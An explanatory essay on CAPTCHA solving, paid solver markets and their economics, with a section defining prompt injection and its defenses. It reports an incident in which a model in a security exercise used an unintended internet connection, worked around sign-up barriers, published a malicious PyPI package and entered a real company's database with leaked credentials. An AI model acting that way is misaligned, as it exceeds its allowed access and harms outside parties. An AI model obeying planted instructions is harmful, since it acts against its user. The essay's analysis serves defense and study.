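# Why CAPTCHAs survive after being broken, and whether the same argument can justify prompt injection defenses

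## What CAPTCHAs and prompt injection defenses are meant to stop

A CAPTCHA is an automated test that a website places before an action, such as opening an account, to let people through and keep programs out. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's original test, a human judge tries to work out, by conversation, which of two players is the machine, whereas a CAPTCHA uses a program as the judge. Luis von Ahn and colleagues introduced the term in 2000, but the tests are slightly older. *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005), whose title uses another name for CAPTCHAs, traces the first one to 1997, when researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation wanted to stop programs from submitting web addresses in bulk to the AltaVista search engine.

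*Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010), a study of the businesses that sell CAPTCHA solutions, gives the usual definition of a CAPTCHA as a test that people can solve easily and that a computer can easily generate and grade but not easily solve. A program can grade a test it could not solve because it starts with the answer. For a distorted-text CAPTCHA, it picks the letters, warps a picture of them, and then compares the original letters with what the visitor types. Any other program has to work out the letters from the picture. The "P" in CAPTCHA stands for "Public", which means that this should stay hard even for an attacker who has read the code.

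Chellapilla and colleagues proposed that people should pass a CAPTCHA about 90% of the time, and programs no more than once in 10,000 tries. They thought even a 1% pass rate for programs might be too high, because a program that fails can try again at almost no cost.

CAPTCHAs now come in several kinds. The oldest common kind shows distorted letters and digits, often behind lines and clutter, and the visitor types them out. An image grid has the visitor pick out the pictures that contain some object, such as boats in the example from CS 161's *CAPTCHAs*, a chapter in a university textbook on computer security. A checkbox labeled "I'm not a robot" either passes the visitor at once or leads to a further challenge (a visible task). The third version of Google's reCAPTCHA service uses an invisible score and needs no action from the visitor. According to Google's *Choosing the type of reCAPTCHA*,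 it gives the site the score, and the site decides what to do with it. A browser check, such as Turnstile from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, runs small tests in the background, like making the browser do a short computation or looking for quirks that reveal an automated browser.

Most of the arguments about CAPTCHAs also apply to Cloudflare's Turnstile, which does the same job in the same place, even though Cloudflare sells it as an alternative to CAPTCHAs and a test with no visible task doesn't fit the classic definition well. What counts as a CAPTCHA also keeps changing. In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of a wider product for detecting fraud, which Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, describes as protecting more than 14 million domains. The product adds a QR code challenge for when a site suspects an AI agent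 and wants a human to step in.

### What happens during one sign-up

Suppose someone opens an email account on a site that uses reCAPTCHA. The sign-up page loads a script from Google that collects signals about the browser and the visit. When the visitor presses the button to create the account, the script requests a check from Google. The visitor may have to solve a challenge, depending on the kind of CAPTCHA and how suspicious the visit looks. Google then sends the browser a token, a string of characters tied to that one check. The browser submits the token with the completed form to the site's server, which sends the token to Google to get the result.

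A simple checkbox CAPTCHA returns success or failure. The newer version that Google Cloud documents returns a risk score between 0.0 and 1.0, which estimates how likely the visit is to be legitimate, and codes for the reasons behind the score. The site might admit visitors with good scores, require phone confirmation from those with middling scores, and refuse those with bad ones.

The site's server has to get the result from Google directly because an attacker controls their own browser and can make it report anything. According to Google's *Verifying the user's response*, a token also expires after two minutes, and the site can check it only once. Without these limits, an attacker could solve one challenge and use the token to open many accounts. Cloudflare likewise requires sites to validate a token before they complete a login or a sign-up. A valid token doesn't show that the person who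 solved the challenge is the person who wants the account, so attackers can hire people to solve challenges for them.

### What the tests guard, and what a pass is worth

The classic use of CAPTCHAs is to protect account creation, since free email accounts are useful for sending spam. Sites also put them in front of comment forms, where spammers post links to raise their search rankings, and login pages, where a program could otherwise try one password after another. Ticketmaster used them on ticket searches, and won a default judgment against a company that sold software for getting past them. Other sites use them to slow down scraping, the automated copying of their pages. A less obvious example, from CS 161, is a site that runs a heavy computation on every picture a visitor uploads, which an attacker could overload with junk uploads.

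In most of these cases a single pass is worth very little. Motoyama and colleagues report that Gmail accounts once sold on the underground market for about $8 per thousand, or 0.8 cents each. They put the revenue from one spam message at roughly 0.001 cents, but this figure came from a single earlier study of pharmaceutical spam, and they warned against relying on it too heavily. Five years earlier, Chellapilla and colleagues had used a minimum of 0.0025 cents per message and noted that many spammers earned five to ten times that. These estimates are rough, but in all of them the money comes from repeating something that earns a fraction of a cent each time.

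Some things behind a CAPTCHA are worth more. A ticket to a sold-out concert can be worth its full resale markup to whoever buys it first, and a correct password can be worth whatever is in the account. The CS 161 chapter ends with a rule of thumb that CAPTCHAs do not work if the thing they guard is worth $0.10 or more to an attacker. That threshold seems too high, because the same chapter puts the price of getting past a CAPTCHA at "a fraction of a penny", so even a pass worth one cent would repay the attacker.

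### Three meanings of "broken"

People can mean different things when they call a CAPTCHA broken, and much of the dispute over whether to keep CAPTCHAs comes from confusing those meanings.

In one sense, a CAPTCHA is broken when a program can solve it often enough, but researchers have set different thresholds. Chellapilla and colleagues set theirs at 0.01%. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, thought this too ambitious because random guesses can succeed, and called a scheme broken at 1%. The developers of reCAPTCHA set their limit at 5%. A test that software passes 3% of the time is therefore broken by the first two standards but not by reCAPTCHA's.

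A CAPTCHA can also be called broken because an attacker can hire a person to solve it. In a sense, the test has still worked correctly, since it let a human through. Businesses that sell solutions charged as little as $1 per thousand when Motoyama and colleagues studied them. Making the distorted letters harder for software to read doesn't prevent this, and may make the test harder for honest visitors.

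The last meaning of "broken" is that the CAPTCHA no longer reduces abuse. This is a claim about attackers' behavior, so neither a program that solves the CAPTCHA nor a list of solving prices can settle it alone. If solving costs more than a pass is worth, some attackers will stay away even though all of them could get in. But a CAPTCHA that no program can solve is useless if the attackers all hire people to solve it and can easily afford to.

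The economic standard for CAPTCHAs predates their technical failure. In 2005, *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPS)*, by Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, already described the aim as raising the cost of an automated attack "to an unprofitable level". In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues judged CAPTCHAs against three purposes. They thought CAPTCHAs had succeeded at telling people from machines, since no general solving program existed and nobody could make a business out of writing new ones. In their view, CAPTCHAs had failed to prevent automated access, because a million solutions cost about $1,000, but still limited it by reducing the attacker's profit. Software now passes most kinds of challenge, so the first judgment is out of date. This affects the judgment about limiting access only if software makes it cheaper to pass a CAPTCHA.

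### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack on AI systems built around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The attacker puts instructions in text that the system reads as data, and the system follows them. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages, and one of them, a gardening newsletter, contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to finish with a short poem about tomatoes. The assistant writes the summary and adds the poem, even though the user didn't ask for one and the newsletter's author had no authority over the assistant.

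Some writers use the term "prompt injection" more broadly. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* includes cases in which the user types the manipulative text, and compares them to a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The closer comparison for CAPTCHAs is the narrower kind of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text that someone else's assistant reads.

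The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the newsletter as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give the newsletter less weight. This training produces a tendency, often a strong one, but it can fail on wording that the training did not cover. No separate mechanism inside the model stops it from treating the newsletter's words as instructions.

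Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and a carelessly written site runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the site's own command and the contents of the field to the database separately, so that the database never executes what the user typed. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned security professionals not to expect the same remedy for prompt injection. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) summarizes the argument that fixes for SQL injection depend on a clear separation between data and instructions, and that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection in the same way. Schneier on Security calls the problem unsolvable, but a few lines later says that nobody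 knows whether a model can be immune while commands and untrusted input share a channel. The second statement seems the safer reading of the evidence.

The stakes of a prompt injection depend on what the system can do besides write, since a stray poem is harmless. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to assume that a successful attacker can do as much harm as someone with direct access to the system's tools. For an assistant that can send mail, this includes forwarding private messages to a stranger. For a browser agent, an AI system that operates a web browser on a user's behalf, it includes whatever the user's logged-in accounts permit, possibly payments.

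Developers can respond in two broad ways. One is to try to stop the model from obeying planted text, by training it to resist or by filtering what it reads. The other is to assume that it will sometimes obey and restrict what it can then do, for example by requiring the user's approval before it sends any message. The NCSC wants more of the effort to go into these restrictions, enforced by ordinary software, because a language model acting as guard could also be fooled.

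The usual measure of such a defense is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed in a given test. If testers send an assistant 1,000 planted instructions and it follows 10, the rate is 1%. This rate can mislead in the same way as the pass rate of a CAPTCHA-solving program. Bursztein and colleagues pointed out that a solver can skip the images it is unsure of, which raises its success rate on the ones it answers. An attacker on an AI system can also be selective, so a rate measured with a fixed list of old attacks may be a poor guide to the success of an adaptive attack, one designed or revised to beat the specific defense in place.

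An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of tries. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten tries and about 63% after a hundred. Real tries are not independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a defender may notice them. Motoyama and colleagues found, for example, that many web forums blocked an address after five to seven wrong CAPTCHA answers. Still, a defense that stops 99% of attacks can be strong or weak, depending on how many tries the attacker gets and how much the attacker gains from one success.

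A site can tolerate a CAPTCHA that lets some bots through, because a fake account may be worth less than a cent and the site can close it later. Prompt injection defenses also let some attacks through, which raises the question of whether the argument for keeping an imperfect CAPTCHA can justify relying on an imperfect prompt injection defense. A defense is worth keeping if it does more good than harm. Relying on one means giving an AI agent access to mail, files or money that its user would otherwise have withheld.

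## The case that CAPTCHAs have failed: programs that solve the challenges

A CAPTCHA depends on people being better than programs at some task. The technical case against CAPTCHAs is that people have lost this advantage on the older challenges, and that it has become too small to rely on for most of the newer ones.

### The "win-win" claim

The inventors of the CAPTCHA expected that programs would eventually solve it, and they saw a benefit in that. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues modeled the test on cryptography. Just as a cipher depends on a mathematical problem that nobody can solve quickly, such as factoring a very large number, a CAPTCHA would depend on an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence, such as reading distorted words. They called this a "win-win situation" because sites could tell people from programs until somebody broke the test, and breaking it would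 mean solving a useful AI problem.

Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA as a test that most people pass with high probability, and for which any program that often passes could be turned into a solution to a hard AI problem. They call a problem hard if no existing program solves it and AI researchers agree that such a program is difficult to find. They knew that relying on researchers' opinion was a weaker foundation than cryptographers like, because many of the same researchers agreed that programs would eventually solve all such problems. But a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the short time a visitor takes to answer it, while a secret message may need to stay secret for decades. If a CAPTCHA is later broken, the site can switch to another kind of challenge, and the break doesn't undo the protection it had before.

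The paper also shows that if people pass a challenge more often than programs do, by any margin, a site can separate them by setting several challenges in a row and admitting only visitors who pass more than a certain number. If the best program succeeds 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row lowers its success rate to 1%. But people sometimes fail too, and the number of challenges needed to separate the two groups reliably grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many challenges. By this theory, a CAPTCHA has failed when the margin is gone or is so small that no visitor would sit through the challenges.

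The win-win claim holds only if the underlying AI problem is useful, according to the paper, and if passing the test requires solving that problem. If a program gets past the puzzle with a simple trick, nobody learns anything. The two wins also go to different people. The owner of a forum that fills up with spam accounts gains nothing from better computer vision.

### Distorted text

A program that reads distorted text has to separate the characters (segmentation) and then identify each one (recognition). Recognition means choosing among a few dozen known shapes, which a program can learn from labeled examples. Segmentation is harder because the program can't reliably find where a letter ends without first identifying the letter. For example, an "r" pushed up against an "n" looks like an "m". One wrong cut usually makes the program misread the characters on both sides, and a single misread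 character is enough to fail the CAPTCHA.

*Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) describes a program that solved two early CAPTCHAs without first cutting up the image. EZ-Gimpy, which Yahoo was using, showed one distorted word against a cluttered background. Gimpy showed several words and asked for three of them. According to *High Level Description*, a page that explains the method, the program compared points in the picture with points on each of the 26 letters to get a few candidate letters, worked out which were consistent with each other, and looked for plausible words among them. It read EZ-Gimpy 92% of the time and got all three Gimpy words 33% of the time, both above 5%, the most lenient threshold for calling a CAPTCHA broken.

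This break fits the win-win claim well. Mori and Malik explain on their project page, *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, that they used general-purpose methods for recognizing objects, and that the same basic ideas had been used to find people in photographs and match handwritten digits. The CAPTCHA was a demanding test set because its designers had made the clutter to confuse programs.

Drawing on breaks like this one, Chellapilla and colleagues argued in 2005 that programs could already name single distorted characters about as well as people could, so designers should make segmentation, the separating of characters, the hard part by crowding the characters or running arcs through them. This delayed attackers for a while, but in 2008 Jeff Yan and Ahmad El Ahmad published a segmentation attack on the text CAPTCHAs of Microsoft and Yahoo. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a proposal from Google Research for a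 different kind of test, mentions reported break rates as high as 60% for Microsoft's Hotmail. In 2011 Bursztein and colleagues ran one solver against the text CAPTCHAs of 15 major sites and broke 13 of them by their 1% standard. The other two, Google's own and reCAPTCHA, were especially hard to segment.

Solvers then no longer needed a separate segmentation step. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network developed at Google to read house numbers in street photographs, rather than to solve CAPTCHAs. The network took in the whole image and produced the whole number, so it learned to find and identify the digits together. When the same kind of network was trained on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text, it read 99.8% correctly.

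Few outsiders had as many labeled examples to train on as Google, so its result did not give every spammer a solver. That lack of training data is no longer an obstacle. In a 2026 test described below, four general-purpose AI models, none of them built to solve CAPTCHAs, each transcribed distorted text correctly 100% of the time.

### Image grids

As text challenges became easy for programs, sites turned to pictures. The second version of Google's reCAPTCHA shows nine photographs, or one photograph cut into 16 squares, and the visitor must select every photograph or square that contains a given object, such as a crosswalk. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) reports that its program solved 100% of these CAPTCHAs, compared with 68 to 71% in earlier work. That comparison omits *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (Hossen, Tu and colleagues,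 2020), whose solver had reached 83.25%.

The program reached 100% even though its image recognition was imperfect. Plesner and colleagues further trained a publicly available image-recognition model on about 14,000 labeled pictures. It then chose the right label out of 13 for 82.4% of test pictures. It was right about every hydrant and 97% of buses, but only 84% of bridges. At 82.4% accuracy per picture, a program would get a whole grid of nine right only about one time in six, if its mistakes were independent.

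It passed anyway because reCAPTCHA responds to a wrong answer with another challenge. A program that gets one grid in six right has about a 92% chance of getting at least one right in 13 attempts. This estimate is rough, since deciding whether a picture shows a bus is easier than choosing among 13 labels, and reCAPTCHA may require more than one correct grid. In the experiments, the median number of challenges per pass was 9 in one condition and 13 in another. The 100% is therefore a rate per visit, however many challenges the visit took, while the 83.25% reported by Hossen and colleagues was a rate per challenge. This difference could account for much of the apparent jump from 83.25% to 100%.

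Plesner and colleagues found no significant difference between the number of challenges their program needed to solve and the number people needed, and concluded that "we are now officially in the age beyond captchas". This seems fair for the puzzle alone. But when the program made every visit from the same network address, it got through only 20 visits. On the 21st, reCAPTCHA kept issuing challenges until the researchers gave up after about 200. This didn't happen across 100 visits when the program changed its address each time, so something other than its ability to recognize crosswalks stopped it on the 21st visit. The researchers ran these tests on Google's demonstration page, so the results don't show how the program would have fared on a site with stricter settings.

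### General-purpose agents

Each of those solvers had to be built for one family of challenges. A multimodal model, which takes in images as well as text, can attempt a challenge nobody prepared it for by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click, drag or type. The most informative test of such models so far is in *HLL*, short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification" (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026).

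Song and colleagues built ten families of CAPTCHA. Some ask for recognition, such as typing distorted text or clicking icons in a given order. Others ask the visitor to drag a slider or jigsaw piece into position, restore scrambled tiles, or combine logic with arithmetic. Eight models tried all ten families on a clean page. The researchers then made the task more realistic in three ways, each tested separately. They surrounded the CAPTCHA with irrelevant or misleading content, made five of the families harder, and, for eight families, checked the interaction trace, which is the record of what the agent did on the page. With the trace check on, a right answer counts only if the agent's clicks and drags look plausible and follow the rules of the puzzle. The table gives average success rates in percent.

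| Model | Clean page (10 families) | Cluttered page (10) | Harder variants (5) | Answer only (8) | Answer and trace (same 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |
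| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

On a clean page, the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored at least 96% on eight of the ten families. It did worse at clicking icons in order (55.5%) and rearranging a board (63%). Its 62% on the harder variants covers only five families, and it averaged almost 98% on the easy versions of those five, so the drop is larger than it appears in the table. Designers can therefore still make puzzles harder for the best of these models, but only up to the point where people start failing too.

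The trace check had the largest effect and changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Its score on tile restoration fell from 96.5% to zero. The model could find the answer, but the page would not accept the sequence of actions it used.

Even the lowest rate in that column, 1.3%, is above the 1% at which Bursztein and colleagues called a CAPTCHA broken, so I think the column gives only limited support to keeping CAPTCHAs.

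The agents were also general models, with no special preparation for the trace rules. An attacker who knew that a site checked the trace would try to pass the check, as Plesner and colleagues did when they had their program imitate human mouse movements. However, Song and colleagues point out that their rules do not cover everything a commercial provider checks.

A small model trained specifically for CAPTCHAs can solve far more of them than a general model. In *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 16,000 practice puzzles of eight kinds and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. It solved 82.9% of new puzzles, compared with 47.4% for the best general model they tried. It also solved 71.0% of a set of 100 screenshots of CAPTCHAs from live websites. The screenshots test only the visual part of the job, and Wang and colleagues did not study behavioral checks.

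*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison with people, because its human testers worked through the same 4,000 puzzles, of 20 kinds, in the same interface as the models. People solved 94.1%, though there were only two testers. A trained model with 9 billion parameters solved 71.7% on the first try, and three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2%. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model had solved only 11.4%, mostly because it failed to press the submit button. It averaged 56.6% on the four kinds of puzzle that submit automatically and almost nothing on the 16 that require a click, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't solve the puzzles.

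The repetition argument of von Ahn and colleagues can be used to test whether a 22-point margin between people and programs is enough for a site to use. Suppose a site sets ten of these puzzles at random and admits anyone who solves at least nine. About 89% of people would get in, and the trained model would get in about 18% of the time. Chellapilla and colleagues had wanted 90% for people and 0.01% for programs. But no site could ask its visitors to solve ten puzzles. Most sites instead offer a second puzzle after a failure, which would let the model in about 92% of the time.

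The same data suggest that a site would do better to use only the kinds of puzzle on which the model trailed people most. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the 20 kinds accounted for three-fifths of the gap between people and their model before its final stage of training, so the model at that stage trailed people by about 70 points on average on those four. Those puzzles would still make a working test, at least until somebody trained a model on them, and Zhang and colleagues have released both their puzzles and their solver to the public.

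### A puzzle that needs no AI

Low scores by AI models can also mislead because an attacker doesn't have to use an AI model. *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM* (Fehrensen and Hubler, 2026) tested AI models on three kinds of CAPTCHA from darknet sites, with ten examples of each. In one kind, the visitor rotates a round piece of a photograph until it lines up with the ring around it. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven out of ten and took 67 seconds on average. GPT-4o and two versions of Grok 4.20 each got one out of ten, which is about what guessing would achieve, since the piece has only eight possible positions.

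An ordinary image-processing script solved all ten examples in 0.006 seconds each. It uses decades-old mathematics to find the rotation at which the edge of the piece best matches the edge of the ring. Ten examples are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, but a speed difference of more than 10,000 times doesn't depend on the sample size.

The models' explanations showed that they often recognized what was in the picture but failed at the geometry. In a puzzle that asks for the one open circle among many rings, Grok correctly described the target as a cyan ring in the lower central area, but its coordinates were too inaccurate to click on it. When Fehrensen and Hubler let the models call the scripts as tools, GPT-4o and Grok solved every circle and rotation puzzle. Gemini solved eight out of ten rotation puzzles because it sometimes replaced a correct script answer with a wrong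 one. The script didn't help with the third kind of puzzle, picking out insects in a grid, where Gemini alone got a perfect score.

The rotation puzzle fits the win-win claim poorly. Solving it taught nobody anything about AI, and it was broken by all three proposed thresholds on the day it went up, because random guessing among its eight possible answers succeeds 12.5% of the time. It is also unusually exposed for a CAPTCHA because the site has to rely on the puzzle alone. Visitors to these sites switch off JavaScript to avoid being tracked, so the site can't watch how they move the mouse, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*.

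### Claude Mythos 5 and the Python Package Index

The best-known evidence that CAPTCHAs have failed comes from an accident. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security exercises. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had been assigned to hack a fictional company and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model set out to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an account to do this, and creating one required passing a CAPTCHA.

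Colin Fraser, a data scientist, found the model's trouble with the CAPTCHA in the 1,022-page transcript that Anthropic released, and journalists then reported it. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, wrote that the CAPTCHA had stumped the model. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of the model repeatedly going over the same images to find the shape that didn't match, until the challenge expired and it had to start over. According to *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, the model read a text challenge easily, but even after it had learned to pass the picture puzzles, it took more than two minutes to reason through them. Its token had expired by then, so the time limit had become a test of speed.

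Dellinger (2026) is more careful in the text of *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs* than in the headline, writing that these models cannot solve a CAPTCHA "efficiently". The same news report from Ukraine says that Claude Mythos 5 eventually got through after speeding up its decisions. It is also unclear whether newer models share the problem. Schneier mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs, but adds, "It's hard to know what to believe right now."

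Anthropic's timeline shows that the obstacles to signing up, taken together, delayed the model by some 1,300 actions, but it doesn't show how much of that delay the CAPTCHA caused. The model settled on its plan by about action 70 and published the package at about action 1,400. In between, it spent roughly 200 actions trying email providers and another 260 looking for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. It even looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. An attacker with a working email address and a few cents for a human solver would have signed up much sooner.

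The model got past the obstacles. It found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, registered, and published three versions of the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malicious code. One of these systems leaked its credentials in the process, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

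## The case that CAPTCHAs have failed: people and services paid to solve them

Claude Mythos 5 lost time on PyPI's CAPTCHA partly because it tried to solve the challenge itself. An attacker can instead pay a solving service a fraction of a cent to have a hired person or the service's own software solve it.

Paid solvers can defeat a CAPTCHA whatever the puzzle is, because a correct answer shows at most that some human gave it. A site has to choose challenges that nearly all its visitors can pass, so nearly anyone hired to solve them can pass them too.

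CAPTCHAs that watch the visitor's behavior also have this gap. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which proposes a different kind of test, points out that they still don't tie the token to the browser in which the CAPTCHA was solved.

A time limit doesn't help much either. Stefan Savage, who co-wrote the 2010 study of solving services with Motoyama, commented on an article on the security news site Krebs on Security (2012) that sending a puzzle from California to China and back adds about a fifth of a second, while the time ordinary visitors take varies by many seconds. One service returned half its answers in under ten seconds, so a limit short enough to stop its workers would also stop many honest visitors.

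### Customers, retailers and workers

An attacker's program sends each challenge it encounters to a retail solving service, which charges the attacker for solutions. A worker site, which may belong to the same company under another name, shows the challenge to someone who solves it. In one example from Motoyama and colleagues, the retailer charged $2 per thousand solutions and the affiliated worker site paid its workers $1.

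A customer needs only the letters to pass a distorted-text CAPTCHA, but most newer CAPTCHAs require a token. A worker gets the token by solving the CAPTCHA, and the service passes it on to the customer. The worker may never visit the site. In *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues describe putting CAPTCHAs on their own page and ordering solutions from several services. They received valid tokens, but none of the services visited the page.

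Dan Woods of the security company F5 signed up with a Russian service in 2021 as both a worker and a customer. Woods earned about 0.7 cents for solving 23 text CAPTCHAs. The service paid workers $0.30 per thousand text CAPTCHAs and $1.01 per thousand reCAPTCHAs, and charged customers $0.75 and $2.99. Workers therefore received 40% and 34% of the price (the article misplaces a decimal point and gives 4% and 3.4%). Krebs on Security calculated in 2012 that someone who solved six puzzles a minute for eight hours would earn between $1 and $2.88 a day.

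### The market in 2010

Motoyama and colleagues bought CAPTCHA solutions from eight services over about five months, starting in September 2009. Every five minutes they sent each service one CAPTCHA from a collection covering 25 popular websites and reCAPTCHA. Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per thousand. At all but one of the services, 86 to 89% of the answers were correct. The median response took 14 seconds, and three-quarters of the answers arrived within 20 seconds.

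The accuracy figures are approximate because the researchers had no answer key and counted the most common answer among the services as the right one. When they checked about a thousand CAPTCHAs by hand, this method failed on just over 8% of them.

The researchers estimated that the industry could solve on the order of a million CAPTCHAs a day. That seems cautious, since the largest service solved 27 to 41 per second for them without signs of overload. Even the lower rate would exceed two million a day if sustained. The services did get busy at certain hours, however. One solved 8 CAPTCHAs per second at its base price of $2 per thousand, then 18 per second a few minutes later, when the researchers offered $5.

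To find out where the workers lived, the researchers made CAPTCHAs out of number words in 21 languages. Apart from English, the workers did best in Chinese. In another set of CAPTCHAs, the workers had to enter the current time, and 78% of the usable answers matched the time zone that includes China. The most expensive service, ImageToText, did well in a wide range of languages and got two right in Klingon.

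Because solving CAPTCHAs needs no skill and can be done anywhere with an internet connection, wages fell quickly. Advertisements offered workers as much as $10 per thousand solved in 2007, about $1.50 in mid-2008 and $1 in mid-2009. By 2010 the usual offer was $0.75, and some workers earned only $0.50.

The services also adapted to new puzzles. In December 2009 Microsoft began using Asirra, a CAPTCHA that asked visitors to pick out the cats among 12 photographs of cats and dogs, on one of its sites. Within about five weeks a retail service had added support for it, charging $4 per thousand, twice its normal price. Its workers solved only 46.5% of the Asirra puzzles the researchers sent, and took a median of 39 seconds. So the new puzzle made solving slower and more expensive for a while, but an attacker could still get past it for less than a cent.

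Krebs on Security concluded that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective at preventing automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. Motoyama and colleagues had seen similar prices but thought that CAPTCHAs still worked by reducing attackers' profits.

### Why people beat software, and how software caught up

Once someone has built a program that solves a CAPTCHA, each further solution costs almost nothing. Even so, human solvers were outcompeting programs in 2010, and Motoyama and colleagues used a calculation to explain why. Suppose it costs $10,000 to build a solver that gets 30% of a new kind of CAPTCHA right, and that labor costs $0.50 per thousand solutions. The solver pays for itself after replacing $10,000 worth of labor, which takes 20 million correct solutions, or about 67 million attempts.

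A software solver was unlikely to last long enough to earn back its cost. News of a program that could read reCAPTCHA's distorted words came out on December 15, 2009, and by January 24 reCAPTCHA had changed its images. To earn back its cost in those 40 days, a solver would have needed half a million correct answers a day, about half of what the researchers estimated the whole industry could produce. The program got 30% of an older set of reCAPTCHA images right and 18% of a newer set, while people got 75 to 90%, so a site could also notice a drop in its overall pass rate and switch to new images. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried software and that it was "a big waste of time".

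Every part of this calculation has since moved in favor of software. Solvers are cheaper to build. Plesner and colleagues started from a publicly available image-recognition model, and *Robot Visions* (2026) describes reCAPTCHA solvers that need no training on CAPTCHA pictures and no paid AI service. Solvers are also accurate enough that their failures no longer give them away, and they can earn back their cost on more sites. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Secure is Your Website?* that popular websites have stopped writing their own CAPTCHAs and now get them from outside providers, so a program that beats one provider's challenges can work on all the sites that use it. The challenges also change less. Nguyen and colleagues note that the nine-picture grid Google introduced about a decade earlier is still common.

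At the end of the 2010s, researchers began to find that software was about as good as people at solving CAPTCHAs. Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Security of Modern Image Captchas*, identified 152 solving services and compared their own programs with the workers at eight of them. The programs succeeded almost as often and were much faster. Hossen and colleagues sent 500 reCAPTCHA challenges to each of five human services. Three did slightly better than the researchers' program and two did worse, but the program was more than 3.5 times as fast as the fastest service.

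By 2023, software was competing with paid human solvers. Jin and colleagues bought solutions from five services, four of which advertised that they used only people. The fifth advertised that it used only AI, and its fast, steady response times supported this. It was the cheapest of the five for every kind of CAPTCHA, and it solved more than 80% of most kinds. It charged $0.80 per thousand for reCAPTCHA's image challenges, while one of its human competitors paid its workers $1 per thousand for image CAPTCHAs and so would have lost money by matching that price. The AI service failed completely on FunCaptcha, a set of puzzles from Arkose Labs, but so did two of the human services.

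The software that undercut human solvers was specialized, and general-purpose AI models are still an expensive way to pass a CAPTCHA. *Robot Visions* reports that an earlier agent built on GPT-4o solved 60.7% of challenges across 26 types at 2.4 cents per attempt, or about $40 per thousand passes. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at under 10 cents per success on the kinds of CAPTCHA that such models handle well, and at 10 to 100 times more on six harder kinds, which it concludes are economically unattractive to attackers who use such models. But those attackers can hire people instead, so the six kinds protect a site only if people also find them hard or no solving service supports them.

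### What solving costs in 2026

In *Broken Gates*, the most recent test of the market, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tried seven solving services on login pages they had built. The services charged between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand solutions, depending on the service and the kind of CAPTCHA. The researchers placed 100 orders with each service for every kind it supported, and counted a trial as a success only if the CAPTCHA's own provider accepted the token.

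All seven services succeeded every time on reCAPTCHA v2, the version with the image grids. The six that offered to pass Cloudflare's Turnstile also succeeded every time. hCaptcha, a competitor of reCAPTCHA, did a little better because only two of the services would attempt its challenges. Both succeeded every time on the easy setting. On the hard setting, one still succeeded every time, and the other succeeded 58% of the time.

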